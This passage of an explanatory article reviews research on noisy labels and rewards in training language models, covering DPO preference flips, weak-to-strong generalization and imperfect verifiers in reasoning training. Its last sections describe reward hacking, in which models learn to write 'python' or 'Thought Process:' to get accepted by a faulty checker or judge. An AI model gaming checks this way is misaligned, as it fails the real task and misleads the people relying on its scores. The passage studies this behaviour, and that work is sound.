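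The win rates are noisy evidence. On UltraFeedback, the same model's win rate under ordinary DPO rose from 56.4% with 20% of preferences flipped to 64.4% with 40% flipped, although its accuracy on clean pairs fell from 58.6% to 51.9%. Another language model judged the wins, evidently by criteria that differed from the preferences in the clean test set.

### Weak models as stand-ins for people

People may one day have to train models on tasks that they can't judge reliably. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem by using a weak model in place of the person. They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

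(student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy).

If the weak model is right 70% of the time, and its student is right 80% of the time when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on correct labels, then training on the weak labels has recovered half the gap.

Student models usually did better than the weaker models that labelled their training data. GPT-4, trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on a range of language tasks. Its training loss included a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. On the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward model, however, students typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap between the weaker model's performance and their own when trained on correct labels.

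Label noise partly explains how a student model can outperform the weak model that supervises it. For example, the weak model might answer 20% of yes-or-no questions wrongly, while the student learns the most common label for each kind of question.

| Weak model's errors | Student's accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% of every kind of question | 100% | 100% |
| Half random, half on one kind of question that it always gets wrong | 90% | 50% |
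| All on kinds of question that it always gets wrong | 80% | 0% |

In practice, a capable student may resist some systematic errors because it learned the right answers in earlier training. It can also do worse than the table suggests if it memorises random errors.

Li and colleagues also had vision-language models choose between images from a simulated task. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, the smallest model preferred the worse image 45.8% of the time. By the sample bound, random flips at this rate would multiply the labels needed by about 140, and an agent trained with such flips failed completely, scoring −2,237. An agent trained on the small model's own choices scored −201, because most of the model's errors were on pairs of similar images. But a larger model's errors did more harm than random flips. It was wrong 7% of the time, and training on its choices gave a score of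 −158, against −22 for random flips at the same rate, although that comparison comes from a single run.

### Randomly wrong rewards in reasoning training

For mathematics and programming, a program can often replace the human judge. The language model writes several answers to a problem, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The checker can reject a correct answer because of its format, such as "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2", or accept a wrong one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) associates the first mistake with checkers that apply fixed rules and the second with language models used as checkers.

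A correct answer earns a reward with probability 1 minus the rate of false rejections, and a wrong answer earns one with probability equal to the rate of false acceptances. The difference between them is

J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate.

If both rates are η, J equals 1 − 2η, the factor that governs random flips between two classes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random errors mainly slow learning when J is positive and make the model worse when J is negative. Its programming experiments reproduced the predicted boundary at J = 0.

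*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Other studies found larger losses from less noise. Reversing the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered scores by three to five points in one study, and random flips lowered them by 0.2 to 30.7 points in another, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of the disagreement to training settings. The study with the largest losses used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving away from the original model, so models that learned more slowly ended with lower scores. False acceptances also did more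 harm than false rejections in a test with J fixed at 0.3. A programming model scored 14.6% when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0% when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8% without errors.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which contain no information, raised its accuracy on the mathematics test MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from other families improved little or got worse. According to one explanation, a detail of the training algorithm strengthens habits that the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. A third study found gains outside the Qwen family too and argues that they depend on how strong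 the model is before this training. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. Whatever the explanation, the gain doesn't show that the model can learn from labels at the tolerance limit, since it can't have come from the rewards' content.

### A faulty checker is not a tired person

A tired rater's mistakes have little to do with what an answer contains, so a language model can't get more reward from them by writing differently. But a faulty checker repeats its mistake whenever it gets the same input, so training rewards the model for finding that input.

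One experiment that Gupta and Joshi review used a checker that accepted any wrong answer containing the word "python". The model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%, because always writing "python" earned a reward every time, while solving the problems earned one only 85.6% of the time. When the checker made this mistake at random, half the time, the model didn't exploit it. The randomness protected training because writing "python" then earned a reward at most half the time. A model also exploited a language model judge that had no deliberate fault, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

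The initial noise rate doesn't predict this. If one wrong answer in a thousand contains the trigger at first, the false acceptance rate is 0.1% and J is almost 1. As training makes the trigger more common, the false acceptance rate rises, and the checker ends up accepting nearly everything the model writes. Experiments that simulate flips at a fixed rate can't reproduce this, because the learner's behaviour doesn't affect the noise.

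A reward model trained on human choices is also a fixed program. Random lapses by the raters mostly shrink the gaps between its rewards, but a bias that many raters share, such as a preference for long answers, becomes part of its scores. Even if each rater showed the bias only some of the time, the reward model applies it to every answer, so the language model can exploit it as reliably as it could exploit a fault in a checker.
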